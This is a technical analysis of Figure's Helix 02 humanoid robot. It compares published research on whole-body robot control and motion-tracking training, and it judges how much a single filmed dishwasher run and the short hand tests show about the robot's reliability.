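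Two other VLAs did worse than the modular pipeline, even though they used the same leg controller as *WholeBodyVLA*. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 42% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 57%. When the team replaced *WholeBodyVLA*'s leg controller with a more common type that follows a commanded speed, success dropped from 78% to 54%. That drop was bigger than the gap between *WholeBodyVLA* and the modular pipeline. Nearly all of it came in the second half of the tasks, where the robot did most of its walking and could fail by stumbling or drifting off course even after good decisions about where to step.

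*VIRAL* shows how well a robot with separate controllers for its legs and arms can do a repetitive job. Xue and colleagues had a G1 walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. A vision policy trained entirely in simulation sent commands to HOMIE, which uses a learned controller for the legs and conventional motor control for the arms. The robot completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles. Using the same body controller, an operator with over 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time and a near-beginner 73% of the time. The policy averaged 20.2 seconds per cycle, slightly less than the expert's 21.4.

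This is strong evidence that walking with an object doesn't require a single network for the whole body. But the task was narrow, since the robot repeated one short routine and never had to squat, open a door or use its feet for anything but walking.

### Whole-body policies with two layers

*CHAMP* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that divides the work much as Helix 02 does. A vision-driven policy sends SONIC a latent of 64 numbers describing the whole body's movement, instead of joint targets, and SONIC carries out the movement. The policy also outputs separate commands for the hands. The team recorded 100 demonstrations for each of seven tasks and ran ten trials per task on a G1 with three-fingered hands.

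The robot succeeded in 64 of 70 trials, compared with 52 for GR00T N1.6, the best of six alternatives. The team adapted all six to the same robot interface. In the laundry task, the robot had to keep moving its feet to open a washing machine, load it and step back as the door closed. *CHAMP* succeeded nine times out of ten and GR00T N1.6 six times, but with only ten trials, *CHAMP*'s true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The results show that this two-layer arrangement works on a real humanoid, but they include no comparison with separate control of the legs.

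The longest and hardest task was to scoop popcorn into a bucket, carry the bucket to a table and set it down. The robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with 57 of 60 on the other tasks. In two of the three failures, the scoop pressed too hard against the bucket and the robot lost its grip. Han and colleagues note that even a human operator can fail this way, because the robot provides no force feedback. Helix 02's fingertip sensors address this kind of problem, but *CHAMP* did not test whether such sensors solve it.

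In *CHAMP*, as in Helix 02, success depends on both layers. *VioLA* (2026) separates their contributions by changing only the upper policy and keeping the body controller and the program for the hands fixed. With a GR00T model as the policy, the robot completed all 30 movement trials and 31 of 35 handling trials. With another model, it completed every movement trial but only nine handling trials. How reliably a controller keeps a robot upright is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot will complete a chore.

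Joint targets, which Helix 02 uses between its layers, can also disturb a robot's base if they change abruptly. *QuadArm-VLA* (2026) tested several command formats on a four-legged robot with an arm, and had this problem when GR00T N1.7 predicted joint targets. A robot is less stable on two legs than on four, so a humanoid needs smooth targets, a controller that can handle abrupt ones, or both.

New surroundings are harder still, and whole-body control evidently isn't enough for a robot to work in them. Wang and colleagues trained 12 policies on simulated household tasks, all with SONIC as the controller. The best policy overall succeeded in 80% of attempts at tasks it had practised, 25% at new tasks in familiar rooms and 8% at new tasks in new rooms. No policy did better than 15.5% in new rooms. In a small check with real robots, three of the policies ranked in the same order as in simulation.

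### What the experiments support about Helix 02

These studies make the basic design of Helix 02 credible. *OpenHLM* and *CHAMP* both show a policy directing a humanoid's entire body from camera images while a faster learned controller carries out the movement, on household tasks with 40 to 100 demonstrations each. In one *OpenHLM* task, the robot put a toy in a drawer and pushed the drawer shut with its leg, similar to what Helix 02 does with its hip. The wider field has moved the same way. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 also documents whole-body control based on SONIC.

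The evidence for Figure's stronger claim, that true autonomy requires a single system for the whole body, is much weaker. A robot needs control of every joint to use its feet and hips as tools, and this control probably helps when it lifts and turns with a load. But separate controllers can be very reliable for carrying a plate from one place to another, as *VIRAL* showed. Most of these comparisons come from teams testing their own systems, which they may have tuned more than the alternatives.

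None of the experiments can confirm Figure's numbers. They used other humanoids, with grippers or simpler hands than Figure 03's. In *OpenHLM*, the policy typically issued commands 10 times a second and the controller 50 times, compared with 200 and 1,000 in Helix 02. The results therefore don't show whether the higher rates improve balance, or how much the palm cameras and touch sensors contribute. A success rate from one robot and set of tasks also can't be applied to another, and Figure has not said how many times its robot attempted the dishwasher run or how often it failed.

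A direct test would use the same robot, kitchen and recordings, change only how the legs are controlled, and count successes over many runs. Figure is well placed to run this test because it developed both System 0 and the hand-written code that System 0 replaced, but it has published no such comparison.

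## Learning balance from human movement: simulation training and what published studies show

Figure used motion tracking to train System 0, the layer of Helix 02 that keeps the robot upright. In this method, engineers reward a simulated robot for reproducing recorded human movements without falling. Figure says it trained the network, which has 10 million weights, on over 1,000 hours of human movement in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The company has not published an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time to measure how much each contributes. Other groups have run ablations on similar controllers, mostly on the Unitree G1, and their results help show which of Figure's numbers matter.

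### From human movement to joint angles

Training starts with recordings of people. Cameras in a motion-capture studio follow markers on a performer's body. Engineers can also use suits fitted with motion sensors, or estimate the movement from ordinary video. To train NVIDIA's SONIC controller, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with about 700 hours of motion capture covering walking, gestures, dancing and tool use. Several performers repeated most of the actions.

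A robot can't use these recordings directly, because its limbs have different proportions and its joints have different limits. If the 1.3 m G1 tried to put its feet where a tall person's feet went, it would overstretch. Retargeting converts the recording into joint angles that the robot can follow. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages. They first adjust a digital human skeleton until its limbs match the robot's. A solver then searches, frame by frame, for the joint angles that bring the robot's body parts closest to the recorded pose. Each search starts from the previous frame's solution, which helps keep the motion continuous. For the G1, the result is 29 joint angles per frame, plus the position and tilt of the pelvis.

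Some recordings are unusable even after this. Luo and colleagues removed movements that the robot couldn't physically perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting, which left 611 hours. In *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also discarded clips in which the feet slid badly or sank into the ground. Figure describes its data as "joint-level retargeted", so its 1,000 hours are probably converted movement, but the company doesn't say how strictly it filtered them.

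### Scoring the match

Retargeted movement is only a series of poses. It contains no forces, and a robot that simply played back the joint angles would probably fall over. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, let simulated characters find the forces by trial and error, rewarding them for resembling a reference movement. Most motion trackers for humanoids still use a reward of this general form:

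reward = w₁ × exp(−(pose error / s₁)²) + w₂ × exp(−(velocity error / s₂)²) + w₃ × exp(−(position error / s₃)²) − penalties

Each exponential equals 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. The weight w sets how much a term counts, and the scale s sets how quickly it falls with error.

SONIC's reward has seven such terms, and three of them are enough for an example. The angles of the body parts have a weight of 1 and a scale of 0.4 radians, and their speeds have a weight of 1 and a scale of 1 metre per second. The positions of the head, wrists and ankles have a weight of 2 and a much stricter scale of 0.1 m. Suppose that at one instant the body parts are 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off, their speeds are wrong by 0.3 metres per second, and the head, wrists and ankles are 5 cm out of place:

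1 × exp(−0.25) + 1 × exp(−0.09) + 2 × exp(−0.25) = 0.78 + 0.91 + 1.56 = 3.25

The maximum for these three terms is 4. If the position error grows from 5 cm to 15 cm, the last term drops to 0.21 and the total falls by 1.35 points, to 1.90. At 30 cm, the last term is almost zero, but the total is only 0.21 points lower, at 1.69.

The reward therefore guides a robot well when it is close to the reference but hardly at all once it has strayed. To deal with this, engineers end an attempt when the robot gets too far away (0.5 m for Zeng and colleagues) and start attempts from poses taken from the recording. Peng and colleagues found both techniques critical for fast, athletic movements.

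The penalties discourage movements that score well in simulation but would damage a real robot or make it shake. SONIC subtracts 10 points for moving one joint past its limit, more than the 7 points available from all the tracking terms combined. It also subtracts a tenth of a point for each body part, other than the wrists and ankles, that touches something.

### Practice in simulation

During training, the simulated robot tries slightly different actions from moment to moment. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward the robot will collect from its current situation. The training program then calculates

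advantage = reward collected − reward predicted

and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The critic can use exact information that only the simulator has, such as the robot's true speed. The controller itself receives only what a real robot could measure, and engineers discard the critic after training.

SONIC multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each time step of delay, with 50 time steps per second. A reward one second away therefore counts for about 61% of its value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1%. This training strongly discourages a footstep that will make the robot fall a second later, but gives the controller almost no incentive to prepare for the next cupboard. In Helix 02, the layers above the controller have to do that planning.

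Figure's 200,000 environments let it collect this experience quickly. If each contained one robot moving in real time, they could together cover 1,000 hours of reference movement in 18 seconds. Luo and colleagues list 4,096 environments per graphics processor and used up to 128 processors, or about 524,000 environments. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, used only 8,192 environments on one consumer graphics card. After about 25 hours, they had a controller that worked on a real G1 without further training.

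More environments help, but results also depend on how much movement each simulated robot contributes before an update. Zeng and colleagues varied both this length and the number of processors. The largest setting of both gave the best results in nearly all experiments, while raising only one did not bring consistent gains. Figure reports the number of environments but not the length of movement.

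Practising the hard parts more often also improves training. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more attempts where the robot had been failing. With this method, their controllers learned three recordings, each several minutes long, in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training. Without it, the controllers still failed all three after 30,000 rounds, each time at a difficult moment such as a cartwheel.

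Liu and colleagues first trained a network to copy the outputs of an existing tracker, and its success rate averaged 48.9% across four kinds of unseen movement. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 76.8%. This improvement fits Figure's decision to use reinforcement learning for balance, even though it taught the first Helix its chores by imitation.

### Varying the physics

A controller that has practised in only one simulated world may rely on details that are wrong in the real one. Domain randomisation prevents this by changing the physics from one simulated robot to another. For SONIC, Luo and colleagues varied these properties, among others:

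- the friction coefficient of the ground, from a slippery 0.3 to 1.6
- the centre of mass of the robot's base, by up to 7.5 cm forwards or backwards and 10 cm in other directions
- the zero position of each joint, by up to 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees)
- the robot's speed, with sudden shoves of up to 0.5 metres per second in each horizontal direction
- the target movement, with errors of up to 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) in each joint

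The small joint errors imitate differences in calibration between individual robots. Figure says randomisation lets one controller work across its whole fleet, and these errors are an obvious thing to include. Errors in the target movement matter because System 0 follows System 1's predictions, which will sometimes be wrong, whereas it was presumably trained mostly on clean recordings. Figure describes its randomisation as "extensive" but doesn't list what it varied.

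Liao and colleagues warn that excessive randomisation can cause jitter and make movement worse. They varied only friction, joint zero positions and the trunk's centre of mass, and added shoves. They attribute their smooth transfer to real robots partly to this restraint.

The choice of what to vary in training also determines what the robot can do with its hands. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained two otherwise identical controllers, applying random forces to the robot's hands while training one of them. In free movement the two performed almost equally well. They then hung weights on the right hand of a real G1 and measured how far the elbow gave way. With 4 kg, it moved 15.5 degrees under the ordinary controller and 6.6 degrees under the one trained with forces. The latter also held 6 kg, though the forces in its training never exceeded 20 newtons, roughly the weight of 2 kg. This was a single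 run for each controller, but the difference is large. A robot carrying a stack of plates needs to hold its arms steady under load, and accurate empty-handed movement is poor evidence that it can. Figure hasn't said whether it trained System 0 with loads.

The same study found that controllers benefit from a short memory. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman removed the last ten steps, a fifth of a second, from the controller's input, errors in the position and tilt of the robot's base rose by 38% to 50%. Recent movement probably helps a controller detect things it can't measure directly, such as a slipping foot. Doubling the memory to 20 steps had no clear benefit. Figure doesn't mention a memory among System 0's inputs.

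### On a real robot

To transfer the controller, engineers copy its weights to the robot. Luo and colleagues tested 124 movements once each on a real G1, which completed 123. The average error was 25.7 mm, compared with 22.3 mm in simulation. Almost all of the difference came from the lower body, where the error in the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. The researchers attribute this to contact with the ground, which simulators reproduce imperfectly. An error of five centimetres matters little in an open room but could make a robot's foot miss the edge of a dishwasher door.

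Tests on hardware can also reveal problems that barely appear in simulation. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared two settings for how stiffly the motors hold their targets. Both settings tracked about equally well in simulation, but when the real robot crouched, the stiffer one made its ankles oscillate. Peak torque rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres, while average torque stayed the same.

Liao and colleagues chose 29 difficult clips for their real G1 and report that it could perform them. They mention occasional failures, which they trace to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, for instance while it was getting up from the floor. Figure has released no comparable measurements for System 0, such as how many movements it tested, how far the joints were from their targets or how hard a push the robot can withstand.

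### How reliable are motion trackers?

Success rates for these controllers depend heavily on the test. Luo and colleagues, for example, report a 99.6% success rate for SONIC on kinds of movement absent from its training data. Liu and colleagues list it at 89.4% on HumanTracker, a separate set of 2,500 unseen movements. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, which used recordings from sources SONIC had not trained on, it scored 59.4%.

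The tests used different movements, which explains part of the gap, but much of the rest comes from how they define failure. In SONIC's own test, the robot fails if the height of its pelvis, hands or feet is more than 25 cm off, so a robot that gradually drifts across the room can still pass. The test by Zeng and colleagues compares every body part with its intended place in the room, so drift counts as failure. Their own controller succeeded in 97.8% of these movements when it had data on the robot's position in the room, and in only 25.5% when it didn't.

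For Helix 02, the main question is which layer corrects the drift. If the robot ends up 20 cm too far from the counter, System 1 can detect this and move the targets. A tracker's drift therefore matters less in a complete system than one would expect from the 59.4% figure, as long as the layers above detect it.

Success also depends on the type of movement. On HumanTracker, SONIC completed 93.7% of daily movements and 97.4% of those involving interaction, but only 19.5% of ground movements. HoloMotion-2, the controller by Liu and colleagues, had the best result on ground movements, at 28.7%. Ground movements matter for a household robot because it may well need to get up after a fall, even if it seldom needs to crawl.

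Liu and colleagues also tested their tracker on chores, with a separate model choosing the movements. A real G1 fetched a bottle of water from a refrigerator in 16 of 20 attempts and delivered clothes in 17 of 20. The model choosing the movements was trained on 700 demonstrations of fetching water and 1,300 of delivering clothes.

### What more human movement improves

Figure presents its 1,000 hours of human movement data as a strength, and that is a large amount by published standards. Three studies tested the effect of adding more data.

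| Study | Change in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | From about 22 to 611 hours of one collection | Higher success on unseen movements |
| Zeng and colleagues | From a third to all of one collection | Marginal gains |
| Zeng and colleagues | Several other collections added | Large gains on movements from new sources, little change on the original collection |
| Liu and colleagues | From 300 to 2,971 hours | Average success rose from about 73–74% to 74.7% |

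Variety explains most of this pattern. Zeng and colleagues sorted the poses in their data into groups of similar behaviour and checked how many of the groups each subset contained. A third of their main collection covered 94% of the groups, the same share as the whole collection. The controller improved much on unfamiliar recordings only after they added other sources, which raised the share to almost 100%. Luo and colleagues' smaller subsets kept a range of movement types but had fewer examples, and more data helped most with types of movement the controller had never practised.

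Careful selection can make up for having little motion data. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a general controller trained on only about 3.5 hours of data, after duplicates, poor recordings and movements the robot couldn't perform had been removed. The paper reports that the controller copes with unseen movements and noisy targets. Figure might not do as well with 3.5 hours, since this controller also processed its targets in a special way, but the result makes the number of hours a weak guide to quality. System 0 should handle a wide range of household movements if Figure's 1,000 hours contain many kinds of reaching, crouching, turning and carrying, but most of those hours add little if they are mainly walking.

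Larger networks also track movement better, up to a point. When Luo and colleagues increased SONIC from 1.2 million to 42 million weights, success on unseen kinds of movement rose from 98.0% to 99.6%, reducing failures from about 140 to about 28 of 7,016 clips. The average error fell from 27.7 to 23.8 mm. Zeng and colleagues got strong results with only 3 million weights and found diminishing returns from larger versions of their design.

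System 0 has 10 million weights, an ordinary size for a motion tracker. Its speed is more unusual, at 1,000 commands a second compared with SONIC's 50. SONIC's largest network takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per calculation on the robot's computer, which would be too slow to issue 1,000 commands a second. Speed is therefore a likely reason for keeping System 0 small, although the two robots use different hardware.

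These experiments measured how well a controller follows a movement it is given. They do not show that training on more human movement data makes a robot better at deciding what to do.

### What the line count measures

System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of C++ that Figure's engineers no longer have to maintain, which matters to a company that wants to add new movements quickly. The line count doesn't measure how often the robot falls or how much computing it needs. Figure hasn't said whether the total includes comments, tests or functions that System 0 doesn't perform.

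The count also leaves out the work that a learned controller adds. Engineers have to build the retargeting program, choose the rewards and decide how widely to vary the physics. SONIC's reward alone has seven tracking terms and five penalties, each with a hand-chosen weight. The finished network also runs alongside conventional code, which on the G1 reads the sensors, watches for joints that move too fast, and stops the robot gently when something goes wrong.

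Figure claims that one training method covers walking, turning, crouching and reaching, so its engineers don't need a separate reward for each. Other researchers had already reported success with this idea. *HOVER* (2024) describes a single controller that accepts many kinds of command and outperforms controllers specialised for each kind. The controller has only 1.5 million weights, according to *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture*.

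Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller built specifically to walk at a commanded speed. SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of simulated runs at speeds up to 5 metres per second, and OpenHomie in 43%. But most of OpenHomie's falls happened above about 2 metres per second, and Figure 03's top speed is 1.2 metres per second. The comparison is good evidence that a general controller can handle a wider range of speeds, but much weaker evidence that it walks better at the speeds a robot would use in a kitchen.

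### Where the hip and foot moves came from

Tangermann wrote that the robot's humanlike use of its hip on a drawer and its foot on the dishwasher door in the kitchen film highlights the model's reliance on "motion-captured training data". This conclusion is partly plausible.

Figure refers to "retargeted human motion data" but never says that it used motion capture. The data could equally have come from sensor suits or video. Motion capture is a reasonable guess because published trackers rely on it heavily. But Liu and colleagues assembled nearly 3,000 hours almost entirely from public collections, some of them reconstructed from video, so a company could reach 1,000 hours without filming anyone in a studio.

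The larger problem with the claim is that the data Figure describes trained System 0, which only carries out movements that the layers above it choose. Figure has not described the training data for those layers. Motion tracking wouldn't teach a robot to close drawers, because the reward depends on matching a target movement, regardless of whether the drawer closes. SONIC's reward would even deduct a little for touching a drawer with the hip, though Figure's may differ.

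Luo and colleagues' experiments with a pedal bin show how such a move can arise. They connected SONIC to a VLA and trained the VLA on 200 recordings of an operator making the robot step on the pedal. The robot then opened the bin by itself in seven of ten attempts. In a harder task, it had to pick up a drink can, walk to the bin, press the pedal while balancing on the other leg and throw the can in. After training on 1,000 recordings, it succeeded in six of ten attempts. The operators supplied the idea of using the foot, the VLA learned when to do it, and SONIC kept the robot upright.

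The tracker still needed the right kind of command. When the VLA predicted explicit body poses instead of SONIC's compact codes, success fell from 70% to 20% on the pedal task and from 60% to zero on the longer one. A whole-body move can therefore fail because of the type of command used, even when the layer above was trained on good examples and the controller below can perform the move.

System 1 may well have learned the hip move from an operator too. If Figure recorded the operator's whole body, as Hu and colleagues did with a headset and leg trackers, the move would come from captured human movement, though not from the 1,000 hours that trained System 0. The first-person video from Figure's Project Go-Big is another possible source. But a head-worn camera would often show a drawer closing and rarely show the hip that closed it, so this video seems more likely to teach the robot what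 to do than how to hold its body.

System 0's training probably did help the robot make the move. People constantly shift their weight onto one leg and move their pelvis sideways, and a controller that has practised this thousands of times can do it smoothly. Shoves during training would also have prepared it for a drawer that pushes back. It is harder to say how much of the humanlike style comes from System 0. Some trackers, including HoloMotion-2, can take targets for just the pelvis, wrists and ankles and infer the rest of the posture from their training. But System 1 sends targets for the whole body, so those targets probably already contain much of the style.

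## The dishwasher demonstration: what a filmed run can show

When Figure released Helix 02, it presented the four-minute kitchen film as its evidence that the three layers could finish a whole chore together. Figure describes that run and the shorter tests of the robot's hands as autonomous but gives no success rate for any of them.

### The run in the kitchen

The robot walks to a dishwasher, opens it and takes out the clean dishes. It carries them across the room and puts them away in upper cabinets and drawers, as Tangermann describes. Then it loads dirty dishes into the racks and starts the machine. Much of this takes both hands, because the robot passes dishes from one hand to the other and stacks them before putting them down. The run includes 61 actions, about one every four seconds.

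When it has no hand free, the robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip and uses a foot to raise the dishwasher door. An open dishwasher door lies nearly flat, a little above the floor, so the robot has to stand on one leg while the door pushes down on the other foot. Suppose the door pushes with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of 2 kg, at a point 0.3 m to the side of the standing foot. The robot weighs 598 newtons, so the point where it presses on the floor moves sideways by

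shift = (20 × 0.3) / (598 + 20) ≈ 0.01 m

This is 1 cm, a fifth of the 5 cm between the middle of a 10 cm wide foot and either edge. The force and distance are examples, since Figure has published neither. With these numbers, the door is a modest load. The harder part is probably balancing on one leg while getting the other foot under the edge of the door, especially if the foot has no touch sensors.

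According to Figure, nobody teleoperated the robot, reset the scene or intervened during the run. This matters because a hidden operator can make almost any robot look capable, and a helper who puts a dropped cup back on the counter has done one of the hardest parts of the job. But these assurances cover only the four minutes on film. They would still be true if this were the only successful run in fifty, and they don't cover how carefully Figure's engineers arranged the dishes beforehand.

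### What had changed since September

In *After doing the laundry, Figure AI humanoid robot loads the dishwasher*, Tao (2025) reported on 4 September that the earlier Helix could load a dishwasher. According to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, that model had learned to separate stacked plates, pick up a glass with one hand, turn it and place it with the other, and recover after a bad grasp or a collision. The racks allowed errors of about a centimetre. Much of the handwork in the January film was therefore not new. The September demonstration covered only loading, but by January the robot was also unloading, walking between the dishwasher and the cupboards, putting dishes away and starting the wash.

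Between the two films, TIME reporters watched a Figure 03 at work. TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* (2025) reports that in late September the robot could load a dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help if it dropped something. It often struggled, even in a tightly controlled setting, and could not pick up a towel that fell out of a washing machine. According to TIME's *The Robot in Your Kitchen*, it succeeded with the dishwasher and with clearing a table but had more trouble folding T-shirts.

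Figure could choose which take to publish, so TIME's account of a reporter's visit is more informative about ordinary failures than either film, though it describes the robot as it was four months before Helix 02. Figure has named no outside witness to the January run.

In the autumn, Figure's answer to such failures was more data. A company representative told TIME that errors in towel folding and package sorting had fallen steadily as the training set grew. TIME reported that the towel folding had taken only 80 hours of video. Figure has not said how much video the dishwasher task took, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from more data.

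### Four tests of the hands

The shorter films show tasks that Figure believes vision-only policies cannot do. Figure intends them to show the value of Figure 03's fingertip sensors and palm cameras.

In one test, the robot holds a bottle with one hand and unscrews the cap with the other. The bottle turns with the cap if the grip is too loose and collapses if it is too tight. Touch readings let the policy keep the force between those limits. A camera is poorly suited to this because a bottle may look the same under a light grip and a firm one until it buckles.

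Picking a pill out of an organiser also depends on the palm camera, since the hand often hides the pill from the head cameras. Touch then helps the robot tell whether its fingers have closed on the pill or on nothing. The squeeze between two fingers can easily be strong enough for the sensors to register, but the pill's weight almost certainly isn't. A half-gram tablet weighs about 0.005 newtons, a sixth of the smallest force Figure says a fingertip can detect.

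The syringe test is the hardest to interpret. Figure says the robot must push out exactly 5 ml despite changing resistance, and that touch feedback helps it control the force. Force doesn't determine volume, however. The volume depends on how far the plunger moves:

volume = area of the barrel × distance moved

A syringe barrel with an inside diameter of 14.5 mm has a cross-sectional area of 1.65 cm², so the plunger has to move about 30 mm to dispense 5 ml, and stopping 1 mm late adds 0.17 ml, or 3%. If the syringe held 5 ml to begin with, the robot could push the plunger to the end. Otherwise it has to track the plunger's position, perhaps by reading the scale through a camera or from the angles of its finger joints. Figure doesn't say how much the syringe held, how anyone measured the result or how much error it would accept as "exactly" 5 ml.

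In the last test, the robot takes small metal parts out of a cluttered box. The parts came from BotQ, Figure's own factory. They overlap, and they shift whenever the robot touches the pile, so a grasp that looked good a moment earlier may fail. The robot uses its cameras to choose a part and touch at its fingertips to confirm that it is holding it. Without that confirmation, it might move to the next container with nothing in its hand.

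Touch plausibly helps in all four tests, but robots without it can do more than many specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes devising tasks that were supposed to be too hard for vision alone. Physical Intelligence's robots then managed several of them without force sensing, including putting a key in a lock. However, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, puts their average success across these tasks at about 52% and estimates that the robot was about five times slower than a person at the key task.

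Touch sensors may therefore do more to make delicate work reliable than to make it possible. Figure could test this by repeating each test with the sensors off and counting the failures, but it has published no such comparison.

### Sixty-one actions in a row

A long task magnifies small error rates. Suppose every action succeeds with probability p, no action affects another, and any failure ruins the run. The chance of completing all 61 actions is then

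chance of a complete run = p⁶¹

If each action is 99% reliable, the robot completes about 54% of its runs. At 99.9% it completes about 94%. At 95% it completes only about 4%, though it would look competent to anyone who watched it for a minute.

Recovery changes this a great deal. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its failures, the chance that an action ends well becomes

p + (1 − p) × r

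If p is 95% and r is 90%, the chance of completing each action is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, and the chance of completing all 61 is 0.995⁶¹, or about 74%. With the same first-attempt success rate but no retries, the robot would complete about 4% of runs.

| Actions that succeed first time | Complete runs with no recovery | If it repairs half its failures | If it repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
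| 95% | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 99% | 54% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

Figure says that the kitchen run included "implicit error recovery". This probably means that the policy corrects its own mistakes as it goes, without a separate program. The company doesn't say how many of the 61 actions needed a correction. At 95% reliability, about three would, and if each correction took another four seconds, they would add only 12 seconds to the film. Rivière and Denain provide some outside support for the claim, though for an older model. They observed that in an hour-long film of package sorting with the first Helix, the robot occasionally struggled but recovered without long failures.

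Some mistakes can't be fixed. A robot can pick up a cup that has tipped over, but it can't repair a broken glass, and a fall would probably end the run. If one action in a thousand leads to a mistake like these, no more than 94% of runs can succeed. The robot of September 2025 also couldn't recover the towel that TIME saw on the floor, a problem a person would barely have noticed.

Real actions aren't independent either. A badly placed bowl can block the rack for the next three dishes, so the simple formula overestimates the chance of completing a run. Conditions shared by all the actions in a run, such as lighting, have the opposite effect. If the robot's actions are perfectly reliable in half its runs and 98% reliable in the other half, the average is still 99%, but the robot completes about 65% of its runs instead of 54% because the failures are concentrated in the bad half. The table's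 percentages therefore illustrate how errors add up and aren't an estimate for Helix 02.

### How many attempts?

For a film, a company needs only one good run. If the robot completes a share q of its runs, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a success rate of 54%, three attempts give a 90% chance of at least one complete run. A robot that completes only 4.4% of its runs, the rate for 95% reliability without recovery, needs 52 attempts for the same chance. If each attempt takes four minutes and resetting the dishes takes ten, 52 attempts take about 12 hours, so a team could film a flawless run by an unreliable robot in two days.

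The Decoder noted at the time that Figure had not given the number of attempts or any error rates, but called the run a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations if it really happened without help. The film shows that the robot can carry out the whole sequence, which nobody had seen a Figure robot do several months earlier, but it gives almost no information about how often the robot succeeds.

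Even if Figure filmed the first and only attempt, one success would prove little about reliability. At 95% confidence, it would show only that the robot completes at least 5% of its runs. Showing that it completes at least 90% would take 29 successful runs in a row, because a robot with a 90% success rate would manage that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). Those runs would take about two hours of robot time, plus the work of putting the dishes back, which would be a small expense for a company of Figure's size.

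Sunday, one of Figure's competitors, has published a success count for Memo, its wheeled household robot. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) argues that demonstrations are a poor measure of progress because each has its own rooms, objects, preparation and rules about when a person may step in. For its laundry test, the company fixed these conditions and the grading rules beforehand, and a second grader reviewed every result. Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), and the reported times include retries.

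Sunday ran and graded this trial itself, and folding one garment is a much shorter job than clearing a dishwasher. At the same success rate, the chance of 61 good folds in a row would be about 58%. Readers can calculate that from Sunday's count, but they couldn't from a film of a single run.

### Plastic plates and glass

The dishes in the kitchen film are plastic, as The Decoder pointed out, although Figure says the robot walks while holding "delicate objects". Tony Zhao, Sunday's co-founder and chief executive, also asked why Figure showed only plastic tableware, and Brett Adcock replied by posting a video of a robot handling glassware. This account of the exchange comes from GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese article published eight months after the release.

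Zhao has a competing product to sell, but the question is a good one. To hold an object between two surfaces by friction alone, a hand has to squeeze with at least

grip force = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

As an illustration, a dry plastic cup might weigh 0.5 newtons (50 g) and have a friction coefficient of 0.5, so holding it requires 0.5 newtons of grip. A wet glass that weighs 3 newtons (300 g) and has a coefficient of 0.3 requires 5 newtons, ten times as much. The robot has to squeeze the glass hard enough to stop it slipping and also avoid knocking it against the rack.

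Adcock's reply is reasonable evidence that the robot can hold glass. The September model had already placed a glass in a dishwasher rack, so this isn't surprising. The reply doesn't show that the robot could repeat the four-minute run with a full set of glass and china, and a video of a few successful grasps can't show how often the robot would break something.

That rate matters more in a home than in a film. In a household that washes ten glasses a day, the robot would handle about 3,650 a year. If it broke one in a thousand, the household would lose three or four, perhaps no more than the residents would break themselves. If it broke one in a hundred, the household would lose about 36. A robot with either breakage rate would probably get through a short video without breaking a glass.

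### Epoch AI's assessment

On 10 February 2026, two weeks after Helix 02's release, Rivière and Denain judged Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete of any company's. Their survey considers whichever robot does a task best, whatever its shape, so the comparison was not limited to humanoids. They describe the robot moving glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, the dishwasher and the cabinets, adding detergent and starting the wash.

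They estimate that the robot works roughly 40% slower than a person. A person would need just under three minutes for the four-minute job if this means the robot takes 40% longer, or about two minutes 24 seconds if it means the robot works at 60% of a person's speed. Either way, the robot is fast for its field. The survey puts most robots at three to ten times slower than people, and the other robots it mentions for loading dishwashers and handling cutlery, from SkildAI and Sunday, at four times slower or more.

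The main weakness Rivière and Denain identify is that the robot handles only larger items, not forks, knives or other small cutlery. A thin fork lying flat is hard to grip, and cutlery tends to tangle in a pile. Almost every real load of dishes includes cutlery, so a person would have to finish the job if the robot couldn't handle it. The metal parts in Figure's hand test suggest that its robot might manage forks too, but Figure did not show it handling them in a dishwasher.

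Rivière and Denain don't name the film they assessed. The January film fits best, because the September demonstration included neither unloading nor putting dishes away, and later in September a person still had to start the wash. Their survey has a picture of the robot adding detergent, but neither of Figure's written announcements about dishwashers mentions this step. Either Figure left it out of its January description, or the assessment draws on more than one film.

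Rivière and Denain write in their survey that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's API, which lets software use OpenAI's models, to help the robots understand their progress. Figure had ended its collaboration with OpenAI a year earlier, but it could still be a customer. They don't say whether the robot in the kitchen film used this connection. If it did, an outside model may have done some of the sequencing that Figure attributes to System 2.

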